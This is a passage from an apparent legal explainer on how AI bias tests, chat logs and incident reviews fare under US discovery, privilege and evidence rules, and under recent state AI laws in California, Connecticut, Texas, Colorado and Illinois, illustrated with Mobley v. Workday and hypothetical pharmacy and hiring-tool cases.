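The vendor may retire the model before trial, and the pharmacy cannot save a copy because the model runs on the vendor's computers. The pharmacy can still save its prompts and settings, record the model version, and ask the vendor in writing to keep the model available. Even if the vendor refuses, the written request helps show that the pharmacy took reasonable steps.

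Reproducing an answer also takes more than one attempt, because many chatbots vary their answers to the same question. If the chatbot leaves out the warfarin warning 30 per cent of the time, an expert who asks once has a 70 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Ten attempts reduce that chance to about 3 per cent. The original log is better evidence than a rerun because it records what the customer read.

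Logs also contain other people's private conversations, which complicates keeping and producing them. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had deleted themselves. The parties agreed to end this continuing duty in the autumn. She then ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million logs with identifying details removed. The district court upheld this order in January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample was at most about 0.2 per cent of them. A deployer with a large volume of chats will probably face a similar compromise, since the court limited and anonymised the logs to protect privacy but still required OpenAI to produce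 them.

### Requests, relevance and control

Once discovery opens, the warehouse applicant can send the parcel company a written request for its tests of the hiring tool. The company normally has 30 days to respond. If it refuses, she can ask the judge to order it to hand them over. She must first show that the material is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The judge weighs matters such as the amount at stake, the cost of producing the material and which side has the information. The material does not have to be admissible at trial.

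An organisation seldom has a strong argument that a bias test is irrelevant. Favro reports in *AI Governance* that in *Mobley v. Workday*, the case over AI hiring tools, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler found that the vendor's tests had "probative value" even if they were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact. A trade secret claim does not always prevent disclosure either, because judges can restrict who sees a document.

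A company that never ran a test does not have to run it for the other side. In an order of 19 May 2025, Beeler denied a request for data on the group membership of people in Workday's evaluation data, because Workday had told her that no such data existed. But federal rules let a party ask to test or sample the other side's data. The warehouse applicant could ask to run pairs of invented applications through the tool, with the two in each pair differing only in graduation year.

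The company must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", which matters a great deal when a vendor holds the records. Beeler's order of 29 May 2026 relied on this phrase to deny the *Mobley* plaintiffs the applicant data of Workday's customers. Under Workday's contract, the customers owned the data, and CDF Labor Law notes that Workday stored each customer's data separately. Workday could disclose the data if the law required it, and the plaintiffs argued that a court order would meet that condition. Beeler held that control means a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Workday had no such right because customers could go to court to stop a disclosure.

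The ruling leaves the plaintiffs to seek the data from Workday's customers, some of whom had already responded to subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work together. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, according to Bot Mutiny, so collecting the data from them one at a time would be slow and expensive. The plaintiffs also had a reasonable textual argument for getting the data from Workday, because a party must produce what it possesses *or* controls and Workday's systems held the data. District Judge Rita Lin ordered Workday to respond on the possession question in June. Federal courts in New York often use a broader test of control, based on whether a company has the practical ability to get the documents, so a vendor there might lose on similar facts.

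Under the ruling, a deployer is responsible for the applicant data even if the plaintiff has sued only the vendor. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate access to their scoring data and to the results of any bias testing. This is sensible because a deployer needs those records to defend itself. But a contractual right to demand the vendor's tests would also put them within the deployer's control, so it might have to obtain them for a plaintiff.

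### Attorney-client privilege, work product and the *Upjohn* rule

In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained how attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, applies inside a company. Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, suspected that its foreign subsidiaries had bribed officials, so its general counsel sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed employees. The tax authorities demanded the answers, but the Court held that the privilege covered them, even though many of the employees were too junior to direct the company's response to legal advice.

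The Court also held that the privilege covers communications but not the facts in them, so the tax authorities could question the same employees about the payments. If the parcel company's analyst e-mails the general counsel the selection rates from the March test and asks for legal advice, the e-mail may be privileged. The warehouse applicant can still obtain the underlying applications and calculate those rates. The 3 March report also remains discoverable, even if someone sends a copy to a lawyer the next day, because the analyst wrote it to decide whether the tool was ready for launch.

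Many bias tests have both a legal and a business purpose, and courts disagree about how to decide whether privilege covers them. The federal appeals court for California and other western states asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose. The appeals court in Washington, DC, has asked only whether it was one of the significant purposes, which is easier for a company to satisfy. The Supreme Court agreed to consider the issue but dismissed the case in 2023 without deciding it.

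Work product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers and consultants prepare because they expect litigation. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege in that the other side can obtain factual work product if it has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. Test results from a retired model could meet this condition, because nobody can repeat the test. Courts protect a lawyer's own opinions and strategy almost completely.

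Plaintiffs can claim work product as well. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their copyrighted books, and they attached examples of its summaries to their complaint. OpenAI asked for every prompt the authors' lawyers had tried, including those that had not supported the claim. The court protected the unused prompts as the lawyers' work product (Akin Gump, *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit*, 2026). A job applicant's lawyers could therefore test a hiring tool privately and show the court only some of the results.

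A company that withholds a document as privileged must usually list its author, recipients, date and subject in a privilege log. So the applicant will learn that a test took place, and roughly when, even if she never sees the results. If she disputes the claim of privilege, the judge can read the document privately before deciding.

### The privilege order in *Mobley v. Workday*

Beeler's order of May 2026 is the main ruling on whether a bias test of an AI system can be privileged. Workday had tested Candidate Skills Match, the feature that compares applications with job postings. The plaintiffs asked for the data, the code and the results. Relying on *Upjohn*, they argued that these were facts rather than communications. They added that data scientists had written the code and that regulation rather than legal judgment had determined what to test.

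Beeler protected all three. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, quote her finding that Workday had shown more than "mere direction" by its lawyers. Four facts supported the claim:

- Workday's lawyers curated the data for the tests.
- The overall purpose was legal advice, not business use.
- Only people who needed the material for that advice had access to it.
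- Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

Beeler distinguished *Upjohn* because the lawyers had helped choose the data. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, she found a 2004 ruling from Georgia, *Suboh v. BellSouth*, more relevant. That court held that raw data are not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse them can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Workday claimed privilege over such choices, not over the raw applications.

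This reasoning is persuasive for the selection of data but less so for the results. Choosing to compare older and younger applicants for a particular job reveals a lawyer's legal theory, while the resulting ratio mostly shows how the software behaves. It may be hard, though, to disclose the ratio without also disclosing what the lawyer chose to compare. The order also relied heavily on a declaration by a Workday in-house lawyer about the company's own testing. A plaintiff with evidence that engineers used the same results to tune the product would have a much better argument for disclosure.

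The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived any privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", not keeping its audit data for 2023 and 2024, and sharing 2023 test data for its Spotlight feature with an outside auditor. Beeler rejected these arguments, reasoning that "invoking the mere existence of its bias testing outside of litigation" was not enough for waiver. Workday had not argued in court that the tests proved its tools fair. Houston Harbaugh still advises companies to preserve such data, because a company that loses it may be accused of destroying evidence.

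The plaintiffs won one dispute. Beeler ordered Workday to produce records relating to the federal office that checks contractors' employment practices, and its EEO-1 reports, which are annual counts of its own workforce by race, sex and type of job. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so these documents were relevant to whether it knew of possible disparities. EEO-1 reports are weak evidence of what the tools do because they do not count rejected applicants or record age. Workday still had to produce them, though it could withhold a far more precise test.

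The plaintiffs asked Lin to review the order. On 24 June 2026 she called it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". Under that deferential standard, a district judge can uphold a ruling she might have decided differently. No appeal court has considered the question, and other judges do not have to follow the order.

### Rulings against privilege

Eight months earlier, OpenAI had lost a similar claim in the New York copyright litigation. Its employees had made a spreadsheet that described and evaluated prompts and ChatGPT's responses, according to Mondaq, a publisher of law-firm articles. OpenAI argued that its in-house lawyers had asked for this work to help with copyright compliance. Wang ruled on 1 October 2025 that the spreadsheet was an ordinary business document. Favro notes in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* that it had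 no privilege label and no comments from lawyers. Two entries suggested contacting in-house counsel, but they did not make the spreadsheet privileged.

Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce most of the disputed Slack messages about model training, safety and technical risks, but protected those that contained legal advice. OpenAI's general counsel had set up one Slack channel for legal questions, but Wang judged its messages individually and found that several neither requested nor gave legal advice. The outcome differs from *Mobley* because Workday had detailed evidence of what its lawyers did, while OpenAI had little evidence that lawyers shaped the spreadsheet. The two rulings don't disagree over whether technical work can be privileged.

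Employees can also create unprotected records by consulting a chatbot about their legal problems. Before his trial for fraud, Bradley Heppner, a former financial executive, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to generate 31 documents that he later claimed were privileged. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the judge's two main reasons were that the communications with Claude were not confidential and that no lawyer had directed Heppner to make them.

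The same could happen to a manager at the parcel company who pastes a test report into a consumer chatbot and asks whether the company is breaking the law. *Heppner* would help a plaintiff less if a lawyer had told the manager to use a business version that keeps inputs confidential. The law firm Dechert lists the lawyer's direction and the provider's terms among the facts likely to matter.

Data-breach cases are the closest comparison for a review after an AI failure, because companies investigate breaches both to repair their systems and to prepare for lawsuits. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, for this kind of investigation. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work. Capital One first paid from the existing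 retainer, which it had classified as a business expense, and shared Mandiant's report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the plaintiffs. The court thought Capital One would have commissioned a substantially similar report even if it had not expected lawsuits.

In 2015, a federal court in Minnesota protected most of the lawyers' material after the retailer Target ran an ordinary investigation alongside a separate one for its lawyers. The law firm Clark Hill argued in 2021 that it too had run two investigations, after a hacker had obtained a client's information. The judge found little evidence that the business investigation had produced findings of its own, and ordered the firm to hand over the report. Running two investigations helps only if the business one could meet the company's needs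 on its own.

### Relying on a test while withholding it

Privilege can keep a damaging test from the other side, but a deployer usually cannot rely on a favourable test while keeping it privileged. For example, a company cannot tell a jury that its audit found no bias and then refuse to show the audit. If it relies on privileged material in its defence, the court may order it to disclose that material and any related documents that in fairness should be considered with it.

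Proskauer's *From Best Practice to Exhibit A* warns that an organisation that argues its investigation was thorough can waive privilege over the findings. In *Paknad v. Superior Court*, a recent California case, an employer hired outside lawyers to investigate a discrimination complaint and then relied on the investigation in its defence. A state appeals court ordered the trial judge to look again at the redacted parts of the investigator's material and decide how far the waiver extended (Oncidi, 2026).

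A company can deny an accusation without waiving privilege. OpenAI had deleted two datasets of pirated books and told the plaintiffs that it did so because the datasets were no longer in use. Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived privilege over its lawyers' communications about the deletion, partly by giving this explanation and by denying wilful infringement. Judge Sidney Stein set her ruling aside in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). He held that the explanation revealed no legal advice, and that denying wilfulness is different from claiming a good-faith belief that the conduct was lawful.

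The choice between keeping privilege and arguing good faith can be expensive. A court that finds wilfulness can award up to $150,000 per copyrighted work, while proof of good faith can reduce the award to $200. OpenAI kept its privilege by promising not to present a good-faith defence, though Stein let it use other facts to dispute wilfulness. A deployer accused of knowingly using a biased tool could face a similar choice. It can leave the plaintiff to prove what the deployer knew, or have an executive testify that she believed the tool was lawful and risk disclosing the legal advice behind that belief.

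Tests that a law requires are difficult to withhold because their purpose is compliance, and the law may require the company to publish the results or give them to a regulator. Most federal appeals courts hold that voluntarily giving privileged material to the government waives the privilege against private plaintiffs too. Tests that engineers use to decide whether to launch a system have an obvious business purpose. These are also the tests that a deployer most needs to argue that it took care, so it often loses little by keeping them outside the privilege.

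Restricting access also has a practical drawback, because engineers who never learn what the lawyers' test found cannot fix the system. HR Law Watch, a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr, advises employers to limit privileged audits to people who need them and warns that sharing one with all the senior executives or the AI vendor could destroy the protection. The warning about the vendor is sound, but the one about executives seems too strong, since executives often need to see legal advice in order to act on it.

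### Two sets of tests at the parcel company

Suppose the parcel company has used its hiring tool for a year, with graduation year removed. Its data team tests the tool every month on applications from all depots. In the latest test, the tool selected 39 per cent of applicants under 40 and 36 per cent of older ones, a ratio of 0.92. The team sends the results to the hiring managers and the vendor.

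In May the company receives a lawyer's letter about its depot in Reno. Its outside lawyers hire a statistician, choose which jobs and months to examine, and ask for a comparison of how often the tool advanced younger and older applicants. The tool advanced 96 of 300 younger applicants (32 per cent) and 30 of 150 older ones (20 per cent). The older applicants' rate is 0.63 times the younger applicants' rate, and the gap is about 2.7 standard deviations. The lawyers describe their choices, the results and the legal risk in a memo to the general counsel.

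| Record | Will a plaintiff probably get it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The monthly tests | Yes | The data team ran them to manage the tool |
| The Reno applications and scores | Yes | They existed before the lawyers' review |
| The existence and date of the Reno review | Yes | The company must list withheld documents |
| The statistician's data selection and results | Probably not | Lawyers directed the work and expected a lawsuit |
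| The lawyers' memo | No | It contains confidential legal advice |
| The settings before and after any change at Reno | Yes | They show how the company ran the tool |

The company can show a jury the monthly tests without automatically waiving privilege over the Reno review, because the monthly tests were never privileged. But a manager should not testify that all the company's testing showed the tool to be fair, because that would be misleading and would give the plaintiff a strong argument for making the company disclose the review. The statistician should not be the company's expert at trial either, because the plaintiff could then obtain the facts and data she considered.

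Privilege would protect the company from the Reno figures only temporarily, because the plaintiff's expert can calculate the same 0.63 ratio from the applications from that depot. But she cannot easily prove that the company's executives knew the ratio in May, and their knowledge could affect a claim for punitive damages.

If the company wants credit for correcting the problem, it should create a separate operational record. The lawyers can advise the data team to start testing each depot, without sending the team the memo. In its own June report, the team might identify the Reno gap and recommend a lower cut-off for everyone, then record the result in July. The company could use that record in its defence, but a plaintiff could read it too.

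### The privilege for lenders' self-tests

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in credit, gives lenders a privilege for a "self-test" that they design and use specifically to check their compliance with the Act. The test must create information that the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records. For example, a lender might send pairs of testers with similar finances but different ethnic backgrounds to ask about a loan. The regulation that implements the Act also lets a lender ask people about characteristics such as race for a self-test, which it generally may not do in an ordinary application.

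The requirement for new information excludes many audits of AI models. If a bank reruns 50,000 past applications through its model and compares approval rates, it is analysing existing files, which the official commentary on the regulation treats as outside the privilege. The bank has a better argument if it feeds the model pairs of invented applications, because the results appear in no loan file. But the regulation predates this kind of testing, and it is uncertain whether the privilege applies.

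The privilege also requires the lender to take appropriate corrective action if the results make it more likely than not that a violation occurred. The lender must identify the probable cause and extent of the problem and take steps reasonably likely to remedy both the cause and the effects, but it does not have to admit a violation. As public policy, the corrective action requirement is the main advantage of the self-test privilege over attorney-client privilege, which can protect a finding that a company ignores.

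When the privilege applies, neither applicants nor government agencies can obtain or use the results in proceedings under the Act. They can still learn that a test took place and what method, scope and period it had. The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results to an applicant, an agency or the public, or uses them as a defence. It can also lose the privilege by failing to keep the records that show whether the privilege applies. The Fair Housing Act has a similar privilege for housing loans, but employers have no federal equivalent for hiring tools.

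### The weak self-critical analysis privilege

Companies have asked courts to recognise a broader privilege for honest internal reviews, usually called self-critical analysis. The argument began with a 1970 case in which a federal court in Washington, DC, refused to give a patient's family the minutes of a hospital's staff meetings, because doctors might stop criticising each other's work if plaintiffs could read them. A few courts later applied the idea to employers' reviews of their equal opportunity programmes.

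Most federal courts are now unwilling to recognise a privilege for self-critical analysis. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court for the western states ordered their disclosure, reasoning that companies would carry out routine safety reviews anyway to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. In a 1990 discrimination case, the Supreme Court had also rejected a privilege for universities' confidential reviews of professors, because it was reluctant to create one that Congress had considered and not provided. A deployer would be unwise to design its testing programme on the assumption that this privilege will protect the results from disclosure.

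Statutes give hospitals better protection. State laws protect many reviews of doctors' work by other doctors, and a 2005 federal law protects certain safety information that hospitals prepare for specialised patient safety organisations. A hospital's review of a mistake by its diagnostic AI might qualify under either. The patient's original medical record would not, and federal courts do not always apply the state privileges to federal claims.

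### Incident reviews and admissibility at trial

A plaintiff who obtains a record still has to persuade the judge to admit it. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using later safeguards to prove a defect, negligence or a failure to warn. If the pharmacy adds a filter in July, the customer injured in June cannot use the filter to prove that the pharmacy was careless. He may use it to prove that a filter was feasible, if the pharmacy disputes that, or to contradict a witness who testifies that nothing more could have been done.

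The rule gives much less protection to the review that led to the filter. Many federal courts distinguish between finding out why an accident happened and preventing the next one. They may admit the pharmacy's finding that the chatbot ignored warfarin while excluding its decision to buy a filter. Some courts have extended the protection to the investigation itself. In *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), the federal appeals court for the western states treated an internal police investigation as a remedial measure. The pharmacy therefore has some reason to put its factual findings and its planned changes in separate parts of the report, so that a judge can admit the findings and exclude the plans.

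If another customer suffers a bleed in August, Rule 407 does not exclude the July filter from her case, because the filter came before her injury. An incident review from June would be especially damaging in her case because it would prove that the pharmacy already knew of the fault. Rule 407 also limits only what the jury may see, so the customer can still request the review in discovery.

The rule against hearsay makes a company's report easier for its opponent to use than for the company itself. The rule generally excludes statements made outside court when they are offered to prove that they are true, but it makes an exception for a company's own statements when its opponent offers them. The warehouse applicant could therefore normally use the analyst's 3 March report to prove the gap. The parcel company could offer the report to show what its managers knew, or as a routine business record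 if the analyst regularly wrote such reports, but courts are suspicious of reports that a company writes with a lawsuit in mind. The company may therefore need the analyst to testify, and the applicant's lawyers could then question her about what happened between the test and the launch.

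## State laws in the United States that give assessments legal weight

The rules on discovery, privilege and evidence determine whether a jury sees an assessment record, but they give little guidance on how much weight a good test deserves or what to infer when a company never ran one. Several states have begun to address these questions in their employment, consumer and privacy laws. Some of these laws let an injured person sue, while others leave enforcement to officials and affect private lawsuits mainly through the records that companies must create or keep.

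### California's employment rules: testing as evidence

California's employment discrimination law lets workers and applicants sue for lost pay, distress and punitive damages. The state's Civil Rights Council writes the regulations under this law, and its rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025).

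The rules forbid an employer to use an automated system that discriminates on a protected ground, subject to any available defence. "Evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts" is relevant to the claim or the defence. The relevant factors are the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the effort, its results, and the employer's response to them.

Suppose the parcel company used its hiring tool in California and a rejected applicant aged 52 sued. The company would stress the quality of its 3 March test, which used 2,000 real applications, and its response of removing graduation year and testing again. The applicant might answer that the test was no longer recent, because she applied in November, after two vendor updates. If she also claimed race discrimination, the test would hardly help the company, because the analyst compared only age groups. If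 the company had launched the tool unchanged, the test result and the company's response would both count against it.

A good test is not a complete defence under this rule, because an applicant can still win if the tool discriminated against her and the employer cannot justify using it. If the employer did not test the tool, she must still show that it had an unequal effect or that the employer intended to discriminate. But the rule makes it hard for the employer to argue that its failure to test is irrelevant, which it could at least try to argue elsewhere.

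The rule doesn't set a minimum sample size or testing interval, or specify who must run the test. A vendor's test can therefore count, but its scope will be a weak point if the vendor tested on other employers' applicants.

Employers must also keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years. A company that avoids testing must therefore still keep data that a plaintiff's expert can use to calculate its selection rates.

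### Connecticut's version, and the words it leaves out

Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 amended the state's employment discrimination law with effect from 1 October 2026. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the use of an automated tool "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination complaint against an employer. The state's human rights commission or a court "may consider evidence of anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts". The Act then lists the same factors as California's.

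Law firms have quoted this sentence differently. An article by K&L Gates on Mondaq quotes the law as directing the commission or court to consider "any evidence, or lack of evidence" of testing. Proskauer quotes the sentence without those words, which matches the enacted text. K&L Gates may have used an earlier draft, because its article refers to an automated employment-related decision "process", whereas the enacted law regulates "technology". "Process" also appears in a separate bill from the same session, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026).

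An employer that never tested could argue that the legislature made testing relevant only when an employer had done it. The complainant could reply that the sentence allows one kind of evidence but does not exclude others, and that a tribunal may always ask what precautions an employer took. Her reading seems better, but unlike a complainant in California, she has no express rule to cite. The word "may" also means that an employer that did test has no guarantee that the commission will give its tests weight.

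Under the same act, an employer that deploys a tool on or after 1 October 2027 must give an applicant written notice before making a decision in which the tool's output is at least a substantial factor. The notice must include the tool's trade name, its purpose, and the categories and sources of personal data it will use. It does not have to include test results, but it would solve a problem for the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, many of whom cannot easily prove that a disputed feature scored them.

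Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules. For violations that occur by the end of 2027, the attorney general may offer an employer 60 days to correct them. Employers' duties begin in October 2027, so this option covers only violations in the first three months.

### Texas: testing as a defence

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class, and provides that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. The parcel company's 3 March figures alone would therefore not establish a violation, but they might help establish one alongside an e-mail in which a manager welcomed the gap.

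A company also has a defence if it "discovers a violation" through testing, including red-team testing, or through feedback from someone who believes that a violation has occurred. It can also rely on a violation found by internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. In the enacted text, this condition applies only to internal review, so a company that finds the violation by testing does not need to follow NIST. Following NIST without discovering a violation is not a defence, although summaries often describe it as one.

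The defence fits the discrimination rule awkwardly. Bias tests measure outcomes, but a violation requires intent, and a company that intended to discriminate usually knows that without testing. The defence makes more sense in a large organisation, where head office might test a hiring tool and discover that a regional manager has set it to reject everyone over 55.

The clause does not expressly require the company to correct what it finds, so read literally, it would protect a head office that discovered the age setting and left it on. A court would have good reason not to read it that way, because continuing to use the setting after finding it looks like a new intentional violation.

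A different provision lets a company avoid a suit by correcting the violation. The attorney general must give written notice and wait 60 days before suing, and cannot sue if the company corrects the violation within that time, documents how it did so, and changes its internal policies. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that can be corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for each that cannot. A continuing violation adds a penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The state cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, so a company can test before launch without risking a penalty for what it finds.

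After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations, and a description of how the company monitors it after launch. A company that never tested its system would have little to provide. The complaint procedure may not help rejected job applicants, because the act's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context.

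The act gives individuals no right to sue. Its defence applies only to suits by the state under the act, so it would not protect the parcel company from an applicant's claim under federal law or Texas's ordinary employment discrimination law, both of which recognise disparate impact. In that claim, the applicant could use the same test report that the company had offered to the attorney general.

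### Colorado: an assessment duty enacted and then repealed

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, would have given assessments the most weight. A deployer of a high-risk system would have owed a duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The deployer would also have had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, data and evaluation metrics, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce that risk.

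A deployer that met these and the act's other requirements would have earned a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove that it had not taken such care. The act also offered a defence to a company that found a violation through testing, feedback or internal review. Unlike in Texas, the company would have had to both cure the violation and follow a recognised framework such as NIST's. The attorney general could have demanded the assessment, but handing it over would not have waived attorney-client privilege.

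The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations, and a year later he and other officials asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it before that date with Senate Bill 26-189. The bill was introduced on 1 May 2026 and signed on 14 May, according to the legislative record in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

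The new act, as signed, omits the old act's requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments, and its defence based on the NIST framework. Some accounts of the new act still list these provisions, including *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The new act also drops the duty of reasonable care, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) confirms.

From 1 January 2027, deployers will have disclosure duties instead. The parcel company must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and can do so with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how to ask for more information. On request, the applicant can learn the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. She can also have factual errors in her data corrected, but she cannot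 demand a correction of the score itself.

She may then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the tool's output. The company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer that rejects 20,000 people a year will probably rely on that limit.

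These reviews could serve as a record of assessment, although the act does not treat them as one. If reviewers reverse 60 of 200 rejections, a plaintiff will argue that the company knew the tool was unreliable. The company could fairly reply that people who ask for a review are not a random sample of those rejected. The same problem affects UnitedHealth's appeal figures.

Colorado's act requires companies to keep, for three years, records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". The listed records include version identifiers, change histories and documentation of "material mitigation changes". Bias tests are not on the list, and the act does not require companies to run them. But a company that changes its tool after finding a gap may need to keep a record of the change. Vendors must also give deployers a description of known limitations and risks, which can help a plaintiff prove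 that harm was foreseeable.

Companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation, but only until 2030 and only if the attorney general thinks a correction is possible. The attorney general can withhold this period when the violation was knowing or repeated. A company that found missing notices in an internal review and then did nothing for months could therefore lose its chance to correct them without a penalty.

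Compliance with the act is no defence to a discrimination claim. Testing matters in such a claim under existing law, and in deciding how fault is divided between the deployer and the vendor.

The attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures and reviews by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) published drafts on 11 August and took comments until 26 October. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that the drafts set detailed standards for when a tool "materially influences" a decision and for what counts as meaningful review. Davis Polk treats the January start as depending on whether the attorney general finishes the rules in time. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the final rules had been adopted.

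### California's privacy rules: assessments for a regulator

California introduced an assessment duty through privacy law while Colorado was abandoning its own. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses above certain size or data thresholds and protect job applicants and employees as well as customers.

A business must complete a risk assessment before it uses automated technology to make a significant decision about a person, such as one on hiring, lending, housing or health care. The definition covers technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s] human decisionmaking". A company may fall outside it if its recruiters understand the score the technology produces, consider other information and have real authority to depart from the score, but not if they approve every score within seconds.

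The assessment weighs the benefits of using people's data against the risks to them, including unlawful discrimination, and describes the safeguards. It also identifies the people who reviewed and approved it, which could matter in a later claim for punitive damages.

| Date | What the business must do |
|---|---|
| From 1 January 2026 | Assess any new covered activity before starting it |
| 1 January 2027 | Comply with separate rules on notice, opting out and access for automated decisions |
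| 31 December 2027 | Finish assessments of covered activities that began before 2026 and are still running |
| 1 April 2028 | Submit information about the assessments completed in 2026 and 2027 |
| Each 1 April after that | Submit information about the previous year's assessments |

The business routinely submits only the number of assessments it completed, the kinds of activity and personal information they covered, and a senior manager's statement, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried them out. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full assessments, which the business must then produce within 30 days. The business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

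Failing to assess is therefore a violation even if the system harmed no one. Individuals cannot sue over it, because California's privacy act allows private lawsuits only for certain data breaches. But an applicant suing for discrimination could request the assessment in discovery, and privilege is unlikely to cover a document that the company wrote to comply with the law.

A California employer's privacy assessment should identify discrimination as a risk, and the employment rules make the quality of any testing for it relevant if someone sues. An assessment that names the risk but records no test could therefore hurt the employer's defence.

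### Illinois: liability for effects without a testing rule

Illinois House Bill 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026. Under the amended Act, an employer commits a civil rights violation by using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in decisions such as recruitment, hiring, promotion or discharge. The Act separately forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class, and requires employers to notify people that they use AI for these decisions.

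The law does not require or reward bias audits, and not doing one has no consequence under this law. Testing is still useful because the law regulates effects, and an employer that does not measure them cannot know whether it is complying.

The new provision also does not mention business necessity, the usual justification in disparate impact cases. An employer would have to argue that it applies here too, and until a court decides, a validation study is a less certain defence in Illinois than under federal law. Workers can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and can later sue.

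### Federal preemption and the challenge to Colorado's law

Federal law could override all of these state laws, which lawyers call preemption, but as of December 2026 it has not done so. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump declared a policy against burdensome state AI laws and created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court. He also singled out Colorado's 2024 act, suggesting that it "may even force AI models to produce false results", according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

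On 9 April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block that act, alleging several violations of the US Constitution, and the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado. On 27 April, the federal court granted a joint request to suspend enforcement. HR Dive (2026) reports that the order gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction or amend its complaint once Colorado adopted either implementing rules or a replacement law. If the period began when the governor signed the replacement law on 14 May, it ended on 11 June.

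The April order concerned the 2024 act, so Mills is wrong to say that it suspended the new act. Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) listed the case as ongoing on 1 June, and no ruling on Senate Bill 26-189 had been reported by early December. The new act should be easier for Colorado to defend because it drops the 2024 act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the executive order attacked. xAI could still object to the mandatory notices, although courts are usually more tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts.

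In July 2026, a federal proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested each federal attempt to override state AI laws since the December order, arguing that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A president acting alone cannot, but a federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, though only within powers that Congress has given it.

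Congress could preempt these laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill with a three-year preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would cover state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A law on how an employer uses a finished hiring tool arguably falls outside that wording, though companies would surely dispute the boundary. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the November midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

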